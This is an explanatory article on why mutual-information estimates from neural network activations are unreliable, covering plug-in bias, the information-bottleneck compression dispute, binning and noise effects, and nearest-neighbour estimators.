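# How reliable are the information estimates used in interpretability and steering tools?

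## Mutual information and why it is hard to estimate from activations

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948, and scientists in many fields use it to detect dependence that a correlation coefficient can miss. Researchers also commonly use it to study neural networks. A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a vector of numbers called an activation. Interpretability is the study of what these vectors represent and how the network uses them. Steering means altering them while the network runs, in order to change its behavior.

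Many interpretability and steering tools report an amount of information, for instance between a layer and a label. They can't measure this amount directly, so they estimate it from a finite sample of activations, each often containing thousands of numbers. The common estimators are inaccurate in known ways on such samples.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy is the uncertainty in a single variable. If $X$ takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, its entropy is

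$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while a coin that always lands heads has zero entropy. A variable with K equally likely values has an entropy of ln K, the maximum for a variable with K values.

For an example with two variables, suppose half the film reviews in a collection are positive, and a feature inside a language model fires on 80% of the positive reviews and 20% of the negative ones.

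| | Feature fires | Feature silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Negative review | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Without the feature, the uncertainty about a review's verdict is 0.69 nats. Knowing whether the feature fired turns even odds into 80:20 odds one way or the other, and an 80:20 split has an entropy of 0.50 nats. The mutual information between the feature and the verdict is the difference, 0.19 nats. In general,

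$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Here $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains after learning $Y$, and $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. The last expression compares the probability of each pair of values with the probability that pair would have if the variables were independent. Mutual information is zero if the variables are independent and positive otherwise. It is symmetric, and for discrete variables it cannot exceed the entropy of either one.

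### Invariance and data processing

Mutual information does not change under any invertible transformation of either variable. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) lists this among the measure's attractions. Rescaling or rotating a layer makes no difference, and neither does scrambling it in a way that could be undone. This is partly an advantage for neural networks, where the scale of a unit is often arbitrary.

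Two activations can have equal mutual information with a property even when the property is harder to recover from one of them. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, construct pairs of small networks that classify the same inputs. In one pair, a single threshold on the first network's output separates the two classes, while the second network's output needs a more elaborate rule. Both outputs carry all the information about the class, so their mutual information with the class is equal. A high value therefore means that some decoder, however complex, could recover the property from the activation, but the next layer or a simple probe (a small model that predicts a property from activations) may be unable to.

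The data-processing inequality is the other property to keep in mind: processing cannot add information. If a label $Y$ relates to the network only through the input $X$, and each layer $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ works only from the layer before it, then

$$I(X;Y) \ge I(T_1;Y) \ge I(T_2;Y) \ge \cdots$$

A deeper layer can make the label easier to find, but it cannot hold more information about the label than an earlier layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, this limit applies to a layer's activations at all word positions taken together. The activation at a single position can gain information with depth because attention brings it in from other positions.

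The inequality holds for the true mutual information but not necessarily for an estimate of it. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that it fails for estimates that first round each activation into bins. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), a study of small classifiers on three datasets, gives an example. In plain feed-forward networks, its binning and clustering estimates of label information rise with depth, although the true value can only fall or stay level. This can happen even when the arithmetic is correct. Rounding destroys less label information once a layer has separated the classes, so the rise reflects how well the bins fit the layer.

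### What interpretability wants from the quantity

Mutual information is usually used to estimate how strongly a representation encodes a concept, a label or a later behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) tracks the information in the representations of three OLMo2 language models (1, 7 and 32 billion parameters) during training. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) analyses each layer of LLaVA, a 32-layer model that answers questions about images. It divides the information about the answer into information found in both the image and the question, information found in only one of them, and information available only by combining them.

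*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) computes mutual information between pairs of attention heads in the language models GPT-2 and BERT to look for dependence between the heads. Attention heads are the components that move information between word positions.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a few active features out of many thousands. To steer with one, someone has to choose which features to push. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) scores each feature by the mutual information between whether it fires and which of two equally likely datasets the text came from. This is the same calculation as in the film-review table, where the feature would score 0.19 nats out of a possible 0.69. Mutual information can also help name a feature. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method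 that explains a feature by the set of words that shares the most information with it.

A feature can carry information about a behaviour without the network using it to produce that behaviour, and Barez and colleagues note that information measures do not directly establish mechanisms. Mutual information can also fail as a measure of dependence. Its true value may hardly vary from one network to another, and a sample may be far too small to recover it. More data solves only the second problem.

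### When the true value is uninformative

Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activation. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information between the input and a layer's activations is usually infinite.

Suppose the input $X$ is a single continuous number and the layer is an invertible function of it. If we divide the range of $X$ into $n$ cells of equal probability, and divide the layer's range at the matching points, the layer's cell identifies the input's cell exactly, so the two cell numbers share $\ln n$ nats. The general definition of mutual information for continuous variables, which *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses in its proof, takes the supremum over all such partitions. The mutual information between $X$ and the layer is therefore infinite, because $\ln n$ grows without bound as $n$ increases.

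Amjad and Geiger prove a much broader version for networks whose units apply a smooth, strictly increasing function such as tanh, or a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values without erasing them. If the input distribution has a continuous part with a well-behaved density, the information is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weights. This holds even for narrow layers, because a network can encode an input in arbitrarily fine variations of a few numbers. Ordinary ReLU units set negative values to zero, so they can merge different inputs and keep the information finite in some cases.

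A finite set of inputs creates a different difficulty. If n distinct inputs are equally likely and a layer maps each one to a different activation, the mutual information between input and layer is the entropy of the input, ln n. For 10,000 images, that is 9.21 nats at every such layer, before and after training. If every image has one label, these layers also hold the full label entropy, so an untrained network does as well as a trained one. The same problem applies to language models, since their inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary.

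When mutual information is infinite, Amjad and Geiger advise against estimating it from data, because the result "reveals more about the estimator and the dataset" than about the true value. This observation is central to the dispute over information planes, which plot a layer's information about its input and its label during training.

Adding noise to the layer makes the information finite and dependent on the weights, but the result also depends on the amount of noise. For example, if a continuous input determines a unit's values, and those values follow a normal distribution with variance 1, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves the unit carrying 2.31 nats about the input. With a standard deviation of 0.01, it carries 4.61 nats, though the network is the same. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) argues that for continuous inputs, even with additive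 noise, the information still reflects the geometry of the activations, meaning how they cluster and spread.

Another way to avoid this problem is to reduce the activation to a coarse summary and measure the summary's information about the dataset. Whether a feature fires is a sound choice of summary because its information about the dataset is finite and changes with the network. The measurement applies only to the summary, and the underlying activation may hold more information.

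### Estimating it from a sample

Suppose the target is well chosen. There are N samples, and the probabilities in the formula are unknown. The plug-in estimator counts how often each value and each pair of values occurs and puts the observed frequencies into the formula:

$$\hat I = \sum_{i,j}\frac{n_{ij}}{N}\log\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{n_i\,n_j},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of samples with the i-th value of $X$ and the j-th value of $Y$, and $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the totals for each value alone. Activations are continuous, so one first has to cut their range into bins. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*, call this the most straightforward and widespread approach.

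Mutual information estimates computed from a table of counts are biased upward. Even when two variables are independent, the counts in a finite sample rarely match the proportions expected under independence, and the formula treats every mismatch as dependence. Because the estimate cannot fall below zero, these errors do not average out over repeated samples.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the bias from an older result about entropy. The plug-in estimate of the entropy of a variable with K values is too low by about $(K-1)/2N$ nats, because a small sample looks less varied than the population. Mutual information is $H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y)$. With $K_x$ and $K_y$ values the pair has $K_xK_y$ cells, so the joint entropy suffers the largest shortfall, and it enters with a minus sign:

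$$-\frac{K_x-1}{2N}-\frac{K_y-1}{2N}+\frac{K_xK_y-1}{2N}=\frac{(K_x-1)(K_y-1)}{2N}.$$

For independent variables the true value is zero, so this is roughly what the estimator reports. With N = 500 it gives the following.

| Bins per variable | Cells in the table | False information predicted by the formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 900 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9.80 |

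With two values per variable, as in the film reviews, the bias is negligible. With 30 bins, two unrelated variables appear to share more than four times the information that the fairly useful film feature actually carries. The formula is meant for large samples, and here the 900 cells outnumber the 500 samples, but its result is still close to the exact expectation, which is about 0.87 nats with equally likely bins. Reducing this bias to 0.01 nats would take about 42,000 samples. The first-order formula has broken down by the last row, where it gives more than ln 100, or 4.61 nats, the most that two variables with 100 values each can share.

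Bias distorts the estimate most when the dependence is weak. Bâ gives an insurance example with three age classes of drivers and four classes of claim, which makes a table of only 12 cells. The true information is 0.0097 nats, and with 100 policyholders the bias is 0.03 nats, three times as large. In Bâ's simulations, subtracting the bias given by the formula brings the average estimate close to the truth, and the correction matters most for samples of up to about 200.

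Repeating the measurement on fresh samples would not reveal the bias. Under independence, $2N\hat I$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $(K_x-1)(K_y-1)$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $2N$ times the bias. With 10 bins per variable and 500 samples, the estimates average about 0.08 nats with a standard deviation of 0.013, so repeated runs would consistently suggest a dependence that does not exist. A chi-square test of independence still works reasonably well because its threshold accounts for the bias, but the raw estimate is misleading as an amount of information.

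### From two variables to a layer

So far each variable has been a single number, but a layer's activations consist of many numbers, one per unit. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe an influential experiment that used 30 bins per unit on a network whose widest hidden layer had 10 units. That layer alone has 30^10 cells, about 6 × 10^14. Coarser bins help little in larger layers, since 100 units with two bins each make about 10^30 cells.

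No dataset is large enough to fill such a table. As the cells become finer, nearly every sample ends up alone in its own cell, and the estimate saturates, meaning that it stays at the largest value the sample allows regardless of the true value. If both variables are activations and every sample has its own cell in each, the plug-in estimate is ln N for N samples, or 6.21 nats for 500 samples. If one variable is a label instead, the estimate is the entropy of the labels in the sample.

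*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* shows that this happens even without an arbitrary bin width. Each unit in a ReLU network is either on or off for a given input, and the pattern of on and off units divides the inputs into regions. The region is a discrete summary that comes from the network itself, so its information about the label is finite and well defined. The sampling problem remains, and the study tracks it with occupancy, the number of occupied regions divided by the number of samples. On a breast cancer dataset with 114 held-out cases, two networks with layers of 25 units reached occupancies of 0.90 and 0.96, so their estimates were at the label entropy by construction.

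Standard corrections did not help there. In the 19 combinations of network, dataset and layer with occupancy above 0.9, the Miller–Madow correction (the subtraction described above) removed 5.4 bits on average. The labels in that study never had more than 3.32 bits of entropy, so the corrected values were negative. Three other, more refined corrections moved the estimate by less than 0.07 bits on average and left it at the ceiling. When nearly every region holds one sample, the counts give almost no basis for estimating the bias.

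The same study merged regions in which the network computes nearly the same linear function. On handwritten digits reduced to at least 10 dimensions, merging at the loosest recommended setting brought the estimate 0.27 to 0.43 bits below the ceiling for layers of 15 units, but estimates for layers of 50 units stayed within 0.004 bits of it. A further experiment trained networks on randomly permuted labels, so they could not learn the real classes. One with three layers of 25 units still showed 2.43 of a possible 2.64 bits of information about the true labels, although its accuracy on them was 15.9% across seven classes. The study's explanation is that points of the same class lie near one another, so any fine partition of the inputs lines up with the classes.

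*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) gives a rough argument for why any method that has to resolve the full density needs so many samples in high dimensions. If each coordinate spans a range A and the finest detail in the joint distribution has size a, covering the space at that resolution takes far more than $(A/a)^K$ samples, where K is the total number of dimensions across both variables. If a is a tenth of A and each variable has five dimensions, $(A/a)^K$ is 10 billion. The paper reports that, in practice, traditional methods often fail beyond about 10 total dimensions. No estimator can work well for every distribution, so each must assume some smoothness or structure.

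Two families of estimators don't use a table of cells. One family, nearest-neighbour estimators, infers density from the distance between each point and its k-th nearest neighbour. These estimators compare the density of points in the joint space with their density in each variable alone.

A critic is a neural network that learns to tell matched pairs, such as an activation and its own label, from mismatched ones. A variational formula turns its scores into a lower bound on the mutual information, and training raises this bound towards the true value.

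Mutual information can sometimes be estimated well between high-dimensional variables. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables from only 10 underlying ones, and critics recovered the information well when given unlimited fresh data. With a limited sample, success depends on whether the data have such a low-dimensional structure, whether the critic can represent it, and whether there are enough samples to resolve dependence within it. So a layer with thousands of units may still be measurable if its relevant variation is simple. Researchers have to test whether it is simple enough by checking the estimate's internal consistency, and Abdelaleem and colleagues observe that few people do this.

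## Binning and the dispute over compression during training

In 2017, binned estimates of mutual information became the main evidence for a theory of why deep learning works. The theory grew out of the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed in 1999. They looked for a representation $T$ of an input $X$ that keeps the information $X$ carries about a label $Y$ and discards the rest. This means minimizing

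$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y),$$

where a larger β gives more weight to the label. In 2015 Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that the layers of a well-trained network should come close to the best possible compromise.

### The original experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tested this on a very small network. Its input was 12 binary digits representing 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns. The label was a yes-or-no property that stays the same when the sphere rotates, with a little randomness added so that the input carried roughly 0.99 bits of information about it. The layers were 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units wide. All layers except the last used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

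They plotted the results on an information plane, a chart on which each layer is a point that moves as training goes on. The horizontal axis shows the layer's information about the input, and the vertical axis shows its information about the label. To compute the coordinates, they cut each unit's range into 30 equal bins and treated the list of bin numbers across a layer as the layer's value. They repeated this for 50 networks with different random starting weights.

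For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers moved up the chart as they gained information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this fitting phase to falling training error. The layers then drifted left for thousands of epochs, apparently losing information about the input. This compression phase was surprising because nothing in the training procedure explicitly rewarded simpler representations.

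They attributed the compression to noise in stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches of data. After about 350 epochs the average update was much smaller than its variation between batches, so the weights moved almost at random. They argued that this diffusion makes each layer as uninformative about the input as the training error allows. They used the leftward drift to support both a theory of generalization, in which compression is largely responsible for the absence of overfitting, and a proposal to replace gradient descent in this phase with simpler random methods.

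The calculation covers all 4,096 patterns with their known probabilities, which avoids plug-in bias. The problem is that this deterministic network keeps the patterns distinct for almost any weights, so the true information about the input stays at log₂ 4,096, or 12 bits (8.3 nats), throughout training.

### Why the binned estimate falls

Let $B(T)$ be the list of bin numbers for a layer. The input determines it completely, so no uncertainty about it remains once the input is known:

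$$I(X;B(T)) = H(B(T)) - H(B(T)\mid X) = H(B(T)).$$

The horizontal axis therefore shows the entropy of the bins, which depends on how widely the 4,096 patterns spread over the cells. If each pattern has its own cell, the estimate is 12 bits. If the patterns share 1,024 cells, four to a cell, the estimate is 10 bits, even though the activations inside a cell differ.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, explains the fall with a single hidden unit. The input is a normally distributed number with variance 1. The unit multiplies it by a weight and applies tanh, and the output is sorted into 30 bins of equal width. The top bin starts at 0.933, which tanh reaches when the weighted input is 1.68. All larger weighted inputs fall in that bin, and large negative ones fall in the bottom bin. The entropy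 of the bins can be calculated directly from the normal distribution.

| Weight | Inputs in the two outer bins | Binned information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 |

The true information is infinite in every row, but the estimate changes with the weight. When the weight is small, the activations stay near zero and occupy only a few bins. As the weight grows, they spread out and the estimate rises. Then tanh saturates, meaning that its output flattens near −1 and 1, and the activations concentrate in the outer bins. The estimate approaches 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between the two ends.

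A tanh network goes through the same changes during training. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function of its input. To learn anything more complicated, it needs larger weights, which saturate its units. A ReLU unit in this model, however, outputs zero for the negative half of the inputs, so they all fall in the zero bin. Its outputs for the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows, so the estimate keeps rising.

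### The replication and the reply

Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the 2017 result with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, divided the range of activations seen during training into 100 bins, and found no compression in the ReLU layers. They also tried other activation functions and two other estimators. The first, a kernel density estimator, treats each activation as if it had Gaussian noise around it and computes information from the distances between activations. They used the second, a nearest-neighbour estimator, to track a layer's entropy, which differs from its information only by a constant if the noise is fixed.

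| Activation function | Shape | Result in the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | Flattens at both ends | Compression with all three estimators, though not in every layer |
| Softsign | Flattens at both ends, more slowly | Modest compression (kernel density) |
| ReLU | Flat below zero, unbounded above | No compression with any of the three |
| Softplus | Smoothed version of ReLU | No compression (kernel density) |
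| Linear | Straight line | No compression (exact calculation with assumed noise) |

A larger network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, gave the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under the kernel density estimator.

During the paper's public review, the original authors accused the critics of not knowing how to estimate mutual information and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Their reply was titled "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", according to *Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022), a study that tried to settle the dispute. Saxe and colleagues responded by adding the kernel density and nearest-neighbour estimates, which still showed no compression in their ReLU networks. In 2019 Noshad and colleagues tested a new estimator on the counterexample and found both phases.

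The counterexample rules out the claim that ReLU networks never show a falling estimate. Saxe and colleagues state in the published abstract that ReLU does not produce a compression phase, though in their discussion they write more cautiously that functions like it "do not always compress". But a better estimator could not support the 2017 result for tanh, because the quantity being estimated is constant. After assuming a noise level, Saxe and colleagues could compute the information in their linear networks exactly, so estimation error could not explain the lack of compression there either.

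They tested the theory's other claims. Tanh networks trained on the full dataset at every step compressed just as much as those trained on random batches, although full-batch training has no randomness to cause diffusion. This undercuts the proposed mechanism and the related suggestion of replacing gradient descent with random methods. Tanh networks trained on only 30% of the data overfitted modestly but still compressed, while some linear networks generalized well without compressing.

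Saxe and colleagues found support for part of the original intuition in a linear network with 30 inputs that mattered for the task and 70 that did not. Its information about the irrelevant inputs grew and then fell, and the fall happened while the network was learning the task, not in a separate later phase. The network's total information about the input showed no compression, so a plot of the total would not have revealed this drop.

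### Changing only the bin width

Bin placement alone can decide the result. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly along a unit's input to tanh, which makes them much narrower near outputs of −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the same network. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, most layers stayed at 12 bits, and only the smallest layers near the output lost information. Unlike the fall with 30 bins, this loss was real, because at the very end of training activations came so close to −1 or 1 that the computer stored different ones as the same number.

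The trend can reverse even in a toy example. Take one tanh unit with no bias and four equally likely inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2. Suppose training raises its weight from 0.15 to 3. The four activations always differ, so the true information about the input stays at 2 bits. The last three columns give the estimate in bits when bins of equal width divide the range from −1 to 1.

| Weight | Activations | 3 bins | 10 bins | 2,000 bins |
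|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | ±0.15, ±0.29 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | ±0.54, ±0.83 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | ±0.995, ±0.99999 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The network, inputs and training are identical in all three columns. With three bins, all four activations start in the middle bin then separate into the two outer ones, so the estimate rises. With ten bins, they start in four separate bins and end in two, so the estimate falls. With 2,000 bins, the estimate doesn't change.

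Estimates of information about the label have the same weakness. If the label is the sign of the input, the unit holds the full 1 bit about it from the start of training, but the three-bin estimate rises from zero to 1 bit, which would look like a fitting phase.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, varied the bin size on the network from the 2017 experiment. The curves changed shape with the bin size, and for small bins they converged to a constant 8.3 nats. Lorenzen and colleagues also varied the number of bins, and found that results from the same network could support or contradict the compression claim depending on that number.

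### Adding noise to the network

Noise makes the information finite, but it matters where the noise enters. In the kernel density estimates, the noise existed only in the calculation, not in the network. Saxe and colleagues show the drawback with a linear network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Making the first weight ten times larger and the second ten times smaller leaves the output unchanged. But if the input and the noise are both normal with variance 1 and the first weight starts at 1, this change raises the hidden unit's information about the input from 0.5 to 3.3 bits. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have different positions on the information plane.

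Goldfeld and colleagues instead added normally distributed noise to every hidden unit during both training and use. Each layer then receives the noisy output of the one before, so the information is a finite property of the actual network and the data-processing inequality holds. Small amounts of noise had little effect on accuracy. A convolutional network for MNIST made 50 validation errors without noise, 51 with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and about 2,200 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

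They also had to estimate the new quantity accurately. Their estimator averages over normal distributions centred on the activations and has a guaranteed error bound. For one plot, that bound required 4 billion samples, but they used 4 million after checking that adding more did not change the result.

In a noisy network, the information is roughly the logarithm of the number of activation clusters that can be told apart despite the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues show this with one tanh unit and four inputs, −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. With a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the information rises as the four activations separate, then dips around epoch 1,000 and again around epoch 10,000 as the three activations of the first class merge. With much more noise, these three are indistinguishable from the start, so the information rises without dipping as the two classes move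 apart. Changing the noise level therefore reverses the trend, as changing the bin width does in the toy example.

The larger experiments followed the same pattern. In a noisy version of the 2017 network, the information in the layer with three units began to drop around epoch 80, when its activations started to cluster. Saturation later pushed the activations into opposite corners of the layer's range, and the information fell further. Constraining the weights kept most units out of saturation and removed nearly all the compression. Test accuracy was 98% with the constraint and 97% without it. In the unconstrained network, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200 while two of the layers were still compressing, which is the opposite of what one would expect if compression prevented overfitting.

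Activations can also form clusters without saturating. A noisy linear version of the 2017 network compressed because its activations clustered and collapsed onto fewer dimensions. Saxe and colleagues had found no compression in their linear networks, but their inputs had the same variance in every direction, and they had warned that real tasks might differ. So whether the estimate falls depends strongly on the activation function, but not only on it.

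For deterministic networks, Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier plots had measured clustering. Binned entropy is a poor estimate of mutual information but an easy-to-compute measure of how tightly activations group together. Even that use fails in wide layers. In the deterministic MNIST network, two bins per unit still gave almost every one of 10,000 images its own cell, so the estimate stayed near its ceiling of 9.21 nats in all layers throughout training. Yet most individual units in the third layer lost entropy, and distances between images of the same digit showed clear clustering in the later layers. The whole-layer estimate missed these changes because it had saturated.

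### Exact values in quantized networks

Lorenzen and colleagues removed the measurement error in another way. They trained networks in which each unit's activation could take only 256 values, and each layer passed these rounded values to the next. Because the bins were part of the network, a layer's entropy exactly equaled its information about the input.

On the 2017 task, the tanh network compressed in its last hidden layer and output layer, and the ReLU network only in its output layer. Information in the earlier tanh layers was high and almost constant. Lorenzen and colleagues conclude that the initial results were not artifacts of binning, but their data support only a narrower claim, that one hidden layer of a similar network really does lose information when its activations are this coarse. With only 16 values per unit, the results looked more like the original plots, but the network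 also fitted the data less well, which they take as a sign that coarse binning discards information the network needs.

The method has limits on realistic tasks. A ReLU network for MNIST showed small compression phases when its hidden layers narrowed to two units, but its accuracy was only about 90%. Wider versions exceeded 95%, but their information stayed at its maximum in every layer except the last. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not resolve the controversy because the result still depended on the architecture.

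### Compression as geometry

Geiger's 2020 survey, *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, tabulates 20 entries by network, activation function and estimator. Six report compression, five report none and nine report mixed results. Two support a causal link between compression and generalization, six reject it, and one makes claims both for and against it.

These entries cannot be counted as answers to the same question, because fixed bins, bins adapted to each epoch and a trained critic measure different things, even if the charts have the same axis labels. Geiger argues that two information planes can contradict each other only if the same estimator produced both. In work by Chelombiev and colleagues that the review covers, the estimated information about the input also depended on the random starting weights. It could rise then fall, fall then rise, only rise, or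 stay the same.

Most of the estimators depend on the distances between activations. Activations that lie close together fall into the same bin or overlap under the same noise, which lowers the estimate. Geiger therefore interprets compression in deterministic networks as geometric. The activations may cluster, or the whole set may shrink relative to the bin width. Shrinking explains why some ReLU networks compress when training penalizes large weights, since smaller weights produce smaller activations. Goldfeld and colleagues had emphasized clustering. Both effects lower the estimate, but measuring the distances within and between classes would show which one happened.

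The review also describes an estimate that a simple check shows to be wrong. Fang and colleagues reported that a network classified MNIST digits with 96.93% accuracy, while a kernel density estimate put the label information in its last layer at about 1 bit. Fano's inequality gives the minimum information any classifier needs for a given error rate. With ten equally common classes, 96.93% accuracy requires at least 3.0 bits. Geiger suggests that the assumed noise may have been too large. The check is easy to run because anyone who trains a classifier already knows its accuracy.

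Geiger still considers the information plane useful as a summary of a layer's geometry, provided the reader knows which estimator was used. For networks with noise or discrete activations, the plane can show actual mutual information if the sample is large enough.

### The question in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still treat it as unsettled whether networks generally go through a compression phase. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) attributes the inconsistent findings to the bias and variance of common estimators and their sensitivity to settings, and suggests that compression may be an artifact of activation functions such as tanh. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists results on both sides, including a 2023 analysis that found fitting and compression in VGG16, an image classifier far larger than the 2017 network.

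The geometric account has meanwhile become more precise. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, connect compression to neural collapse, a late stage of training in which the activations of each class contract towards their average. They rescale a layer's activations to have a maximum length of 1 and add noise of variance σ². They then prove that

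$$I(X;T\mid Y) \le \frac{V}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $T$ is the noisy activation and $V$ is the average variance within a class. The left side is the information about the input that is superfluous for the label, so it must shrink as the classes contract. Sakamoto and Sato also show that this contraction can lag far behind the fitting of the training data, depending on how strongly training penalizes large weights. That would explain a separate late phase without any diffusion.

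The theorem's bound also depends on the noise level σ. If σ is 0.01, the variance has to fall below 0.0002 before the bound guarantees less than 1 nat of superfluous information, while if σ is 0.1, it only has to fall below 0.02. The contraction itself does not depend on σ and can be measured directly.

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) describes many earlier analyses as unreliable even for determining whether a compression phase exists. It re-examines this in networks whose activations take only two values, where the true information can fall and the plug-in estimator is appropriate. Wide layers in these networks still need more samples than are usually available, so the study estimates information only in layers where the estimates are reliable.

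## Nearest-neighbour estimates on compressed activations

Nearest-neighbour estimators infer density from the distances between samples, so they adapt to the data, whereas bins of a fixed width are too coarse where activations crowd together and too fine where they are sparse. Kozachenko and Leonenko used this idea in 1987 to estimate entropy. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger extended it to mutual information in 2004, and their estimator, known as KSG, remains a common choice for variables with few dimensions. A layer's activations usually have far more dimensions, so several recent studies compress them before applying a nearest-neighbour estimator.

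### From distances to entropy

The entropy of a continuous variable is the average of −ln μ(x), where μ is the probability density. The Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator therefore needs a value for ln μ at each of the N samples. *Estimating Mutual Information* derives it in three steps:

1. Find the distance from a sample $x_i$ to its k-th nearest neighbour, where k is a small number such as 3. Draw a ball of that radius around $x_i$ and call its width $\epsilon_i$.
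2. Work out how much probability the ball contains. The exact amount is unknown, but its logarithm has an expected value of $\psi(k)-\psi(N)$ for any smooth distribution. Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers, so the value is roughly ln(k/N).
3. Assume that the density is constant inside the ball. The probability then equals the density times the volume, $c_d\,\epsilon_i^d$ in d dimensions, and this gives ln μ at $x_i$.

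Averaging over the samples gives

$$\hat H(X) = \psi(N) - \psi(k) + \ln c_d + \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ln \epsilon_i .$$

The only approximation is in the third step. Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023) report that it causes a bias above three dimensions. Their paper, *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, uses a 2019 weighted version of the estimator, which combines the distances to several neighbours so that much of the bias cancels.

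### The KSG estimator

Estimating H(X), H(Y) and H(X,Y) separately and then combining them leaves errors that don't cancel. For the same k, neighbours are further apart in the joint space than in either variable alone, so the constant-density assumption causes a different error in each term.

KSG uses the same distance for all three terms. For each pair $(x_i, y_i)$, it finds the k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their distances in x and in y. It then counts how many samples lie closer than this in x alone, $n_x$, and in y alone, $n_y$. The volumes cancel, leaving

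$$\hat I = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \big[\psi(n_x(i)+1) + \psi(n_y(i)+1)\big].$$

For example, with k = 3 and 500 pairs of single-number measurements, the square around one pair contains two other samples and has a third on its edge. The table shows what this pair contributes to the average for different counts, and how many samples would be expected in the square if the variables were independent.

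| Samples close in x | Samples close in y | Expected in the square by chance | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 35 | 2.5 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.8 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.2 | 2.43 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.01 | 4.96 |

In the first row, the square holds about as many samples as we would expect by chance, so the contribution is zero. In the second row, samples that are close in x also tend to be close in y.

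Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger found no systematic error in KSG estimates for independent variables, in any distribution or sample size they tried. They conjectured, but did not prove, that there is none. Individual estimates still scatter around zero, the true value, so some are negative. By contrast, the plug-in estimator with 500 samples and 30 bins per variable gives more than 0.8 nats for independent variables.

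### Strong dependence

The last row of the table shows the largest contribution possible with 500 samples and no ties. Samples inside the square are also close in x and in y, so the counts cannot fall any lower. The whole estimate therefore has a ceiling of

$$\psi(N) - \psi(k) - \frac{1}{k},$$

whatever the true information and however many dimensions the variables have. With k = 3, the ceiling is 4.96 nats for 500 samples and 7.95 nats for 10,000.

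Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, use this ceiling to prove that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the true information I. For two variables, an error of at most ε requires

$$N \ge e^{-(k-1)/k}\, e^{\,I-\varepsilon} + 1.$$

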